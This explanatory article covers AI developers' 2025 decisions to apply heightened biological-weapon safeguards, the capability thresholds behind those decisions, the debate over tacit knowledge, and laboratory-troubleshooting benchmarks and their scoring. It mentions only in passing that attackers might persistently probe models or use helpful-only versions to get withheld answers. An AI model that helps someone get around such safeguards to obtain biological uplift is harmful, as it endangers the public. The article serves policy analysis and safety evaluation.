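# Laboratory troubleshooting help and AI developers' 2025 decisions to apply heightened biological safeguards

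## The 2025 decisions and the thresholds behind them

Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that build the large language models behind the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, have published policies on what they will do if a model becomes able to help someone cause a catastrophe. Between May and August 2025, each company applied, for the first time, the stronger safeguards that its policy reserves for models that could help people make biological weapons. Both called the step a precaution, and neither had shown that its models could do what its policy describes.

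The worry is that a model could give a person with some scientific education the help that used to come only from specialists, which includes both information and something closer to supervision. Experiments fail often, sometimes for reasons that the written method leaves out, and a beginner can lose months to a fault that an experienced colleague would spot at once. Troubleshooting means finding out why an experiment failed and what to change. A model that could do this repeatedly for one person over weeks or months might take the place of that colleague.

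### How the policies work

Under both policies, the developer describes a dangerous ability in advance (the capability threshold), tests new models for it, and commits to a set of protections for any model that has it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Claude Opus 4 came out, groups protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for every Anthropic model up to then. ASL-3 is the heightened standard and covers both deployment and security. Its deployment standard requires Anthropic to show that its defences hold up against persistent attempts at misuse by people with ordinary access to the model. Its security standard addresses theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who holds them can run the model without the company's filters. The security standard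 covers theft by criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not by state programmes that target Anthropic in particular.

What matters most for the events of 2025 is where the policy puts the burden of proof. Anthropic does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before it moves to ASL-3. It has to prove that the model is safely below the threshold if it wants to stay at ASL-2. A full assessment falls due when a model is notably more capable than the last one the company assessed, or when six months of improvements in technique have built up. In that assessment Anthropic must

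- set out the likeliest and most serious ways in which someone could misuse the model,
- produce strong evidence from tests that the model lacks the necessary skills,
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot draw those skills out of it, and
- forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of testing.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the case holds. If it does not, the company must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" by upgrading to ASL-3 and checking that the model does not need ASL-4, the level above. Anthropic expected this to happen, and a footnote in the policy allows for a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

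The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, has the same structure. OpenAI tracks risks in three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one. OpenAI may not release a High model until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level being tested for. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for slower, more expensive studies, including some in a wet lab, where people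 handle real biological or chemical materials. The panel makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

The two policies differ on what to do when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy treats a model as dangerous unless it is proven otherwise. OpenAI's framework gives its Safety Advisory Group three possible next steps after a round of tests: find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. None of these requires treating an undecided model as dangerous. The closest OpenAI comes is a commitment to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross, before any formal finding. Test scores inform OpenAI's decision but do not settle it. OpenAI therefore chose to treat undecided models as High, as its framework allowed, while Anthropic was following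 a rule it had already committed to.

### The two thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the detailed definition, a model reaches it when it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Anthropic clarifies this with a thought experiment that compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with only the online resources of 2023. The attackers have money, up to a year to spend and no specialised expertise at the start.

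OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry describes a model that gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices and so "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" here means beyond what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The High threshold covers only existing threats, while helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one falls under Critical.

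Both definitions depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with some stated alternative, usually the internet alone. OpenAI's definition expresses this comparison with the word "counterfactual." A model that recites a textbook provides no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Because both companies fixed their baselines in the past, the help already available from other chatbots in 2025 is not subtracted from a new model's uplift. Anthropic chose 2023 to find out how much risk the current generation of models was adding, and it concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

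The person in both definitions is a novice with some technical training. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Such a person can read a scientific paper and perhaps follow a protocol, but has no specialist laboratory experience. Neither threshold depends on whether a model could help a member of the public with no scientific training.

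The thresholds are less precise than they sound. Neither company quantifies "significantly" or "meaningful", and the only numbers are pass marks on individual tests. Anthropic admits that it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and it keeps a confidential list of particular capabilities that would worry it. Its policy also defines CBRN-3 in two different ways. The summary table describes help to create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while the detailed appendix describes help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying them. A model would have to help with the whole process to meet the table's definition, but help with the laboratory stage alone could be enough to meet the appendix's.

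OpenAI's framework includes "assistance with laboratory work" in its description of the biological category, and OpenAI gives troubleshooting of laboratory processes as an example of what its tests cover. CBRN-3, by contrast, mentions no particular kind of help, although its allowance of one year suggests a long project more than a single question and answer.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Developers publish their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Many tests of dangerous ability use a helpful-only model, a version of the same model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If the ordinary version refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered. Under its policy, Anthropic also assumes that attackers may get around the refusals or steal the weights,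 so the tests need to measure the underlying ability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 sorts such tests into two kinds. A rule-out test can show that a model is below a threshold, because if the model does badly enough, the testers can be confident that it lacks the ability. Rule-in tests, which can show that a model has crossed a threshold, set a higher bar and are much harder to run, because they typically need trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. A high score on one of these removes a piece of evidence that the model is safe, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

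One of Anthropic's tests, a set of long virology tasks, has the gap built into its scoring. Below 50 per cent, the result counts towards ruling the model out. Above 80 per cent, it counts towards ruling the model in. Anything between calls for further evaluation. The same picture, stretched from one test to the overall judgement on a model, gives the position of the 2025 models:

```
 LESS CAPABLE  ------------------------------------->  MORE CAPABLE

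 RULED OUT           |  NEITHER              |  RULED IN
                     |                       |
 Tests show the      |  Tests no longer show |  Tests show the
 model is safely     |  that it is below,    |  model has crossed
 below the line      |  or that it is above  |  the line
                     |                       |
 Baseline            |  Heightened           |  Heightened
 safeguards          |  safeguards, as a     |  safeguards, as the
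                     |  precaution           |  policy demands
                     |                       |
 Claude Sonnet 4     |  Claude Opus 4        |  (none of these
                     |  ChatGPT agent        |  models)
                     |  gpt-5-thinking       |
```

OpenAI does not use Anthropic's vocabulary, but its public statements put its two models in the middle column, where a developer can neither rule out dangerous capability nor confirm it. The range of capability that column covers depends on the tests as well as on the models. Better rule-in tests would narrow the range by confirming danger sooner. Easy rule-out tests widen it because capable models soon pass them, and a developer can then lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before anyone could show that it is dangerous.

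### The decisions

| Date (2025) | Decision |
|---|---|
| 22 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. |
| 18 June | OpenAI warns that it expects upcoming models to reach High in biology. |
| 17 July | OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent and treats it as High. |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 and treats its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High. |

Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold, and that it could not clearly rule the risk out. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Doubt about the test results was only part of the reason for the upgrade. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that after its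 previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had already decided to give its next most advanced model the enhanced protections, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start finding their faults. The upgrade is therefore weaker evidence of how dangerous Claude Opus 4 was than it might seem. Anthropic also kept the option of returning the model to ASL-2 if further testing cleared it.

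OpenAI's assessment changed quickly over the same months. Its April framework stated that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks. By June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) was predicting that upcoming models would reach the High threshold, its shorthand for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It placed o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, below that threshold. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks, was the first OpenAI launch treated as High. Yet OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) stated that the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold, and cited a series of small gains that might together bring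 a model to it. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the disclaimer for gpt-5-thinking and gave readiness for future updates as the main reason for treating it as High.

OpenAI continued the precaution with later models, treating the GPT-5.6 models it released in August 2026 as High in biology. Anthropic has changed its rules more. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) lists a complete rewrite in February 2026 and a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that May. The 2025 wording is still the right standard for judging the 2025 decisions.

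### What the decisions leave open

Troubleshooting could have affected these decisions in two ways. Models could have done so well on tests of laboratory problem-solving that the developers could no longer call them safe, or concern about troubleshooting help could have determined which conversations the developers set out to block once they had decided to act. The documents give some reason to keep the two apart. When Anthropic explains why it activated ASL-3, it cites Claude Opus 4's stronger results on test tasks related to weapons and the impressions of outside testers. Later, where it explains what its defences are for, the company says that most of the danger lies in help with slow processes, over repeated interactions. OpenAI likewise calls wet lab troubleshooting guidance potentially "risky in the wrong hands" in a passage on how it trains models to respond. But OpenAI also ran several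 troubleshooting tests on both of its High models, so the people who made the decision had those results. Troubleshooting may have influenced the decision to act, the choice of what to block, both, or neither to any great extent.

Observers disagreed early about whether developers were right to adopt safeguards without proof. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision at all. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, recommends that other developers follow OpenAI's example in classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. Deciding which view is right depends on what the tests measured, and on whether a model that can diagnose a failed experiment on paper makes a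 novice any better at laboratory work.

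## Troubleshooting, tacit knowledge and sustained guidance

A model can help someone in a laboratory in at least four ways: by supplying a fact, writing a plan, diagnosing a failure or teaching a manual skill. People arguing about AI and biological weapons often fail to distinguish these kinds of help, although a chatbot can provide some much better than others. A harmless example from a teaching laboratory shows the differences.

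### Four kinds of help

A first-year student has used the polymerase chain reaction, a routine way of copying a stretch of DNA, and wants to check that it worked. She puts the product into a well at one end of a slab of gel, and an electric current pulls the DNA through the gel. Short pieces travel further than long ones, so her copies, which are all the same length, should gather in a single band. In the next lane she runs a ladder, a mixture of DNA pieces of known lengths. When she stains and photographs the gel, the ladder is visible but her lane is empty.

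| Kind of help | What the student might ask | How much of it text can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a fact | How long is the piece I copied, and where should its band be? | All of it. A textbook would do as well. |
| Writing a plan | Which steps, quantities and comparison samples should I use? | All of it, but the plan will rest on guesses about her equipment. |
| Diagnosing a failure | Why is my lane empty, and what should I change? | Much of it, if she reports the right details and can try again. |
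| Teaching a manual skill | How do I get the sample into the well without losing it? | A description of the movement. The steady hand comes from practice. |

Diagnosis works by elimination. The ladder is visible, so the gel, the current and the stain all worked, and the fault must lie in the student's sample or in how she loaded it. An adviser would then ask whether she ran a positive control, a sample that should produce a band even if hers doesn't. If the control has a band, the reaction works and her own DNA is probably the problem. If the control's lane is empty too, she probably left out an ingredient or set the machine to the wrong temperatures. She changes one thing, runs the gel again and comes back with the result. Unlike planning, diagnosis may take several conversations, with bench work in between.

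An adviser can help without touching anything, but the student can report only what she noticed. Suppose she pushed her pipette tip through the bottom of the well and the sample leaked out. A demonstrator beside her would have seen it. A chatbot could list a pierced well among the possible causes, which might be enough to make her watch for it next time, but she would still have to learn to hold the tip steady. Abi Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* stresses the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures need and that people pick up from a mentor at the bench.

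### What makes a question tacit

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people seldom write down and usually learn by doing or from a mentor. OpenAI tried to test for it with unpublished multiple-choice questions, written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The questions concentrate on points in making a biological weapon where lacking such knowledge would hold someone up. OpenAI divides them into tacit knowledge questions and troubleshooting questions. Tacit knowledge questions are obscure to anyone who does not work in the field, so an outsider would have to track down the researchers who wrote the relevant papers or know the right people. Troubleshooting questions are obscure to anyone without hands-on experience, because only people who have tried the protocol know the answers.

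For the gel, a tacit-knowledge question might concern a quirk of a common piece of equipment that everyone in the field works around but no paper mentions. A troubleshooting question might be what caused an odd smear in one lane. Someone who has run fifty gels would recognise the cause at once.

Both definitions fit poorly with the concept of tacit knowledge that the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made famous. He wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall, and physics supplies a formula for how sharply to turn, but nobody learns to ride from the formula. By Polanyi's standard, OpenAI's questions do not test tacit knowledge, because each correct answer is written out as one of the options.

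In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three types. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret, think it too obvious to mention, or don't realise that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person can acquire it only by taking part, as with the natural use of a language. Collins had seen the relational type in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None of them managed it from published papers alone, and the ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The length of one electrical lead mattered, and some early builders passed on the right length without knowing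 that it was important, because visitors copied the machine.

OpenAI's questions mostly concern relational knowledge. The answers were tacit in the sense that hardly anyone had written them down, and they stopped being tacit, at least for OpenAI, once its consultants did so. Language models have a better chance of supplying this type of tacit knowledge than any other. A model has been trained on far more theses, forum posts and passing remarks in methods sections than any one scientist has read, and it may be able to work out an unwritten answer from general principles. If a model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question, the answer was not quite as confined to people with experience as the definition requires, unless the model got there by eliminating the wrong options. A good score is therefore evidence that a model can tell a beginner things that are hard to look up, but it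 is not evidence about the beginner's manual skill.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defines tacit knowledge more broadly. It includes received wisdom, such as the parts of a protocol that nobody writes down, and technical skills that are hard to put into words, such as knowing from subtle visual cues when a reaction has reached the right point. Received wisdom is relational in Collins's sense. Skill in reading visual cues is harder to classify, because a user can give a model that accepts images a photograph they could not have described, though they still have to photograph the right thing at the right moment.

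### The weeks-to-months premise

Both developers assumed that a non-expert would need help for a long time. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expected the projects it worried about most to take weeks or months, and expected non-experts to need "substantial and persistent guidance" throughout, involving dozens of queries. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic said that these processes demand a great deal of knowledge and skill, often fail, and tend to have one or more steps where people get stuck. Dozens of queries over two months is about one a day at most. Sustained guidance here means repeated advice over the life of a project rather than one long answer at the start.

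OpenAI worked from a similar time scale. With outside experts, it mapped the phases of a weapons project and concluded that an attacker would have to probe the model persistently and use it over weeks or months. It named several ways the attacker might use the model, including as a knowledge assistant, as an agent that carries out tasks, and for "multi-modal troubleshooting", in which the user sends images as well as text, as the student might send her photograph of the gel. OpenAI also identified critical steps, where failure would badly slow or end the attempt and where AI would be central to getting through.

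The two companies made slightly different claims. Anthropic was estimating how much help a beginner needs. OpenAI's word "probe" also covers repeated attempts to get an answer out of a model trained to withhold it, which could take weeks even if a single good answer would be enough. Their agreement is also not fully independent, because both took advice from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Both withheld the details of their threat models for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check where the estimate of weeks or months came from.

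Anthropic itself raised the main objection, that a non-expert might get a good plan from a model in one short session and then spend months carrying it out alone. It had no confident view of how likely this was. But it argued that someone with weeks or months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from repeated advice than from a shorter exchange, so it "provisionally excluded" short interactions from its main analysis. As a result, Anthropic designed its safeguards chiefly against sustained guidance.

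That bet depends on what stops beginners from succeeding. If good written instructions were enough, months of advice would add little. Advice would also add little if the missing know-how were entirely manual skill or the shared experience of teams that have worked together for years, since a chatbot could not pass it on. Sustained guidance is most valuable when instructions regularly fail for reasons that an adviser can put into words. Scholars disagree about how much of weapons work fits that description.

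### Is know-how the main barrier?

The belief that the need for practical know-how protects against biological weapons predates chatbots. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) drew on the former American and Soviet programmes to argue that a state could gather the relevant information, and even the expertise, and still fail to produce a weapon. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (2013) published an essay by Kathleen Vogel on the need for more sociotechnical analysis of biological weapons, alongside one by Michael Aaron Dennis on tacit knowledge in the spread of nuclear weapons.

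Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, has since applied the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make it work. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant, its people and local conditions then took another three years of experiments, for a total of five, and the result differed from the original design. She reports that the Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

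The Stepnogorsk staff were professionals with official protocols and samples, and if they could not work from documents, a novice is unlikely to do better. The case is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a chatbot can answer questions and a protocol cannot. A visiting scientist can also watch people work and show them how, while a chatbot can at most look at a picture. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history does not separate what the visitors explained from what they demonstrated. The three years of adaptation might even support the developers' fear, since a good troubleshooter could plausibly have shortened them. A small group would also face different problems from a state plant, with less to coordinate and fewer people to learn from.

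Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that beginners cannot tell good AI advice from bad. A model's instructions can contain critical errors that a novice would follow but an expert would catch, and even correct instructions need adjusting to the local water, equipment and materials. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, although they would still have to test its suggestions at the bench.

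How much this matters depends on how quickly an experiment exposes a mistake. The student with the empty lane doesn't need to judge the advice she gets, because she can try it that afternoon and see whether a band appears. If each attempt takes weeks, or the result is hard to read, bad advice does more harm. The seven specialists whom OpenAI invited to try a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent thought that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills and critical judgement. They also thought that the model's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. In their view, the real threat was a resourceful novice who kept going despite these setbacks. Each specialist had three to five hours with the model, a short time in which to judge help with a project lasting months.

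Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects to analysts who use the term "tacit knowledge" to mean a stock of laboratory tips that nobody has written down yet. Some personal skill is unconscious, so an expert may do something essential without knowing it, and a colleague may pick it up without noticing. Teams also build up communal knowledge that no single member fully holds and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. This resembles Collins's collective type, but at the scale of a laboratory instead of a society. The objection applies directly to OpenAI's questions and to the "received wisdom" half of Anthropic's definition.

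Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, is also sceptical, and considers AI-enabled biological weapons a possible but distant concern. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, she points out that AI systems work with information that people can quantify or codify, and are no use for evaluating the tacit side of weapons work, which mattered in past state and non-state programmes. However, she is discussing the use of AI to detect weapons programmes, and a system that cannot assess an organisation's tacit skills might still be able to explain to one person why an experiment failed.

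Brent and McKelvey take nearly the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), published by the research institute RAND. They argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and that this creates a false sense of security. They break a technical project into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, and ask whether a model can describe each one in words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post about the paper's argument, points out that if tacit knowledge is defined as whatever people cannot easily articulate, then anything a model manages to explain either was not tacit or no longer is.

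Brent and McKelvey's leading example, from chemistry, is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the 2011 attacks. He built a bomb without formal scientific training, relying heavily on what he found online. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, his notes describe how he had to choose between alternatives, work around practical constraints and repeatedly troubleshoot unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

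Even if that comparison is right, complexity is only part of the difficulty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that biological agents are sensitive to handling and to their surroundings, and that both the American and the Soviet programmes at times had contamination problems they could not overcome. Breivik is also a single case, which Brent and McKelvey chose because he succeeded. His example suggests that a persistent person with an internet connection can get further than the sceptics expect, which is alarming in itself. But he had no AI model, so his case does not show that a chatbot would have made much difference.

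Brent and McKelvey held dialogues with three models from 2024, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user. They posted the first version of their paper on 12 June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. If they are right, the heightened safeguards of 2025 came too late, since Anthropic had kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet at ASL-2. But accurate guidance in a dialogue does not show that a novice could carry it out, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects novices to fail at that step.

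Both sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that people can make some tacit knowledge explicit, and Breivik's notes, as the blog post describes them, show that he needed more than written instructions to succeed. The two sides disagree about whether lacking the know-how that a model cannot explain would still stop a determined beginner. Neither old weapons programmes nor Breivik's case can settle this, because nobody involved had a model to consult. Settling it requires trials in which beginners attempt real laboratory work with and without AI.

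Anthropic was unsure how much of a barrier tacit knowledge posed. In September 2025 it wrote that it would worry less if tacit knowledge were enough to defeat any novice, but that a very small laboratory pilot had hinted that the barrier might be lower than many people suggested. It was more guarded in a later risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which described "significant uncertainty" about the danger from Claude Opus 4 and its successors, partly because "experts disagree on the importance of tacit knowledge". Anthropic also did not know how skilled an attacker would be, and it had to test its models on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. It still kept the weeks-to-months premise, but acknowledged that if short interactions turned out to give significant uplift, it would be less confident in how far its safeguards reduced the risk.

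## Tests of whether a model can troubleshoot

Laboratory trials with beginners are slow and expensive, and Epoch AI found none when it reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. The developers used on-screen tests, many of which were benchmarks, or sets of closed questions that a computer can mark. By Epoch AI's count, benchmarks made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations and half of OpenAI's.

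Four of the question sets test troubleshooting. In most of the questions, a model reads about an experiment that went wrong and has to find the cause or the fix. The developer then compares the model's score with an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same questions.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio wrote the best known of the four tests with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. According to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other virologists reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

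A typical question describes an experiment and its result, then asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio chose questions about methods that could be used for both medical research and harm. It left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

SecureBio set the human baseline by giving 36 virologists questions in the areas where they said they were strongest. They could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test and beat 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 per cent, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6 per cent. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, fifteen months before Anthropic activated ASL-3.

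SecureBio had not expected its experts to do so badly. Its explanation is that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and that individuals often depart from that consensus. A model trained on papers, forums and patents from the whole field comes closer to the consensus. SecureBio's author, a virologist, recalls asking several colleagues for advice on pictures of cells and gels during a PhD. The test therefore compares a model trained on the advice of many people with one virologist working alone. That seems a fair comparison for a novice who has nobody to ask, but it doesn't show that a model is better than a well-staffed laboratory.

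A high score shows that a model can give specialised advice that usually takes years of training to offer. SecureBio does not treat the score as a measure of danger in itself, because the test covers standard methods that laboratories use every day, but it argues that the ability carries over to the methods that would worry a biosecurity expert. Later studies would have to test whether the advice improves results in the laboratory. SecureBio also asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched them on such problems would help their work. Almost all expected large gains in productivity, but none was using a language model in the laboratory at the time.

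### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI adapted ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science. Each of the 108 questions presents a published laboratory protocol with a glaring error added and describes the result of following the altered version. OpenAI removed the answer options, so a model has to write its own correction. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of wet lab experience took the test. Their median score was 42 per cent and their consensus score was 54 per cent. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that all its models scored below both. ChatGPT agent did best when it could browse the web. OpenAI blocked some websites and checked the transcripts for cheating.

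The tacit knowledge set that OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific has 60 questions with four options each. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63 per cent, and the consensus score was 80 per cent. Every model in OpenAI's August comparison scored above 63 per cent, but none scored above 80 per cent. The model with the highest score was o3, which OpenAI never designated High.

OpenAI's remaining test, TroubleshootingBench, uses protocols that are not available online. Scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out procedures they had used themselves, substantially changing several steps of any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions for each of the 52 protocols, introducing a subtle or realistic mistake, such as a poor technique for breaking up and mixing a sample, and describing the failed result. Twelve other scientists with doctorates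 supplied the baseline, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4 per cent. The highest-scoring model was gpt-5-thinking, one percentage point ahead of o3.

### SecureBio's non-public tests

SecureBio also tested gpt-5-thinking before its release on three more question sets, which it has not published. It tries to measure one specific capability with each test and then combines the tests into a suite, as a speaker explained in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. According to SecureBio, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work on pathogens that an expert panel considered especially worrying. World Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and SecureBio marks the free-form answers against a rubric.

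OpenAI published the results in the GPT-5 system card. They are averages over ten runs, in per cent:

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4 | 42.0 | 22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7 | 58.3 | 30.8 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0 | 49.2 | 32.4 |
| World Class Biology | 47.6 | 44.1 | – |

The two models' scores are close in every row, given how much each model's score varied from run to run. Both scored well above the experts, and xAI's Grok 4 also did so on the two private tests that have a human baseline.

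The helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9 per cent on the pathogen test, almost eleven points below the ordinary version, even though refusals on these question sets were rare or absent. Removing refusal training evidently does not always reveal greater ability, which complicates the use of helpful-only models to measure it. OpenAI treats all such results as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might raise the scores.

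SecureBio has some commercial interest in this work. It licenses its evaluations to several leading AI companies, according to its *2025 in Review*, and also assesses those companies' models before release.

### Which experts, and which marking scheme

Whether a model has "beaten the experts" depends partly on how a developer combines the experts' results into one score. An average or median describes a typical expert. A consensus score grades the group's most common answer to each question, and it is usually higher because people make different mistakes. If three experts each miss a different one of three questions, they average 67 per cent, but the majority answer to every question is right.

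On the tacit knowledge set, 63 per cent is about 38 right answers out of 60, and 80 per cent is 48. A model with 43 right answers would have scored higher than at least four-fifths of the experts but lower than the same experts voting together. All the models in OpenAI's August 2025 comparison scored between 63 and 80 per cent, so OpenAI could accurately have described them either as better than most specialists or as below expert level.

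A low bar is the cautious choice for a developer that wants to rule out danger, since a model that can't match a typical specialist probably can't replace one. A consensus score is a stricter standard and better suits a developer that wants to show that a model is dangerous.

OpenAI has labelled the same baselines differently in different system cards. The GPT-5 system card gives the 54 per cent on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score and the 22.1 per cent on the virology test as their median. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the 54 per cent as the 80th-percentile score and the 22.1 per cent as a mean. SecureBio also reports the 22.1 per cent as a mean. The samples are small too. The TroubleshootingBench baseline comes from twelve people, so its 80th percentile depends on the best two or three.

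How the test is scored matters at least as much. SecureBio recommends a version of the virology test in which each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. OpenAI used a single-answer version in its earlier system cards, then switched to the recommended version in the GPT-5 card and noted that it was harder.

Suppose a question has five statements. In the single-answer version, a guesser has a one in five chance of being right. In the multiple-answer version, there are 32 possible combinations of true and false, so the chance falls to about 3 per cent. A specialist who judges each statement correctly 74 per cent of the time will get all five right on only about 22 per cent of questions, because 0.74 to the fifth power is 0.22. A model that judges each statement correctly about 85 per cent of the time will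 get all five right on about 44 per cent. The virologists scored close to the first figure and o3 close to the second.

The calculation is too simple, because it assumes that every question has five statements and that mistakes are independent, but it shows how all-or-nothing marking exaggerates differences. Virologists can score 22 per cent while judging most statements correctly, and a model with twice that score is not twice as good at judging each statement. The ranking would be the same whether answers were marked by question or by statement, but the size of the lead would differ. For the same reason, a single-answer score can't be compared with the 22.1 per cent baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that developers reported this virology test in different ways and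 left out many details of their methods.

### Models that passed and models that got safeguards

The table lists the 2025 results alongside the developers' decisions. A dash means there is no comparable score, usually because the test belongs to the other company.

| Model | Virology: above expert average (22.1%) | ProtocolQA, open-ended: above median expert (42%) | Tacit knowledge: above 80th-percentile expert (63%) | Tacit knowledge: above consensus (80%) | Heightened safeguards |
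|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | – | – | – | Yes (ASL-3) |
| o3 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT agent | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes (High) |
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes (High) |

None of these baselines separates the models that got heightened safeguards from those that did not. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, although both beat the virologists' average. OpenAI's three models have identical results in the table, but OpenAI treated two as High and one as below the threshold.

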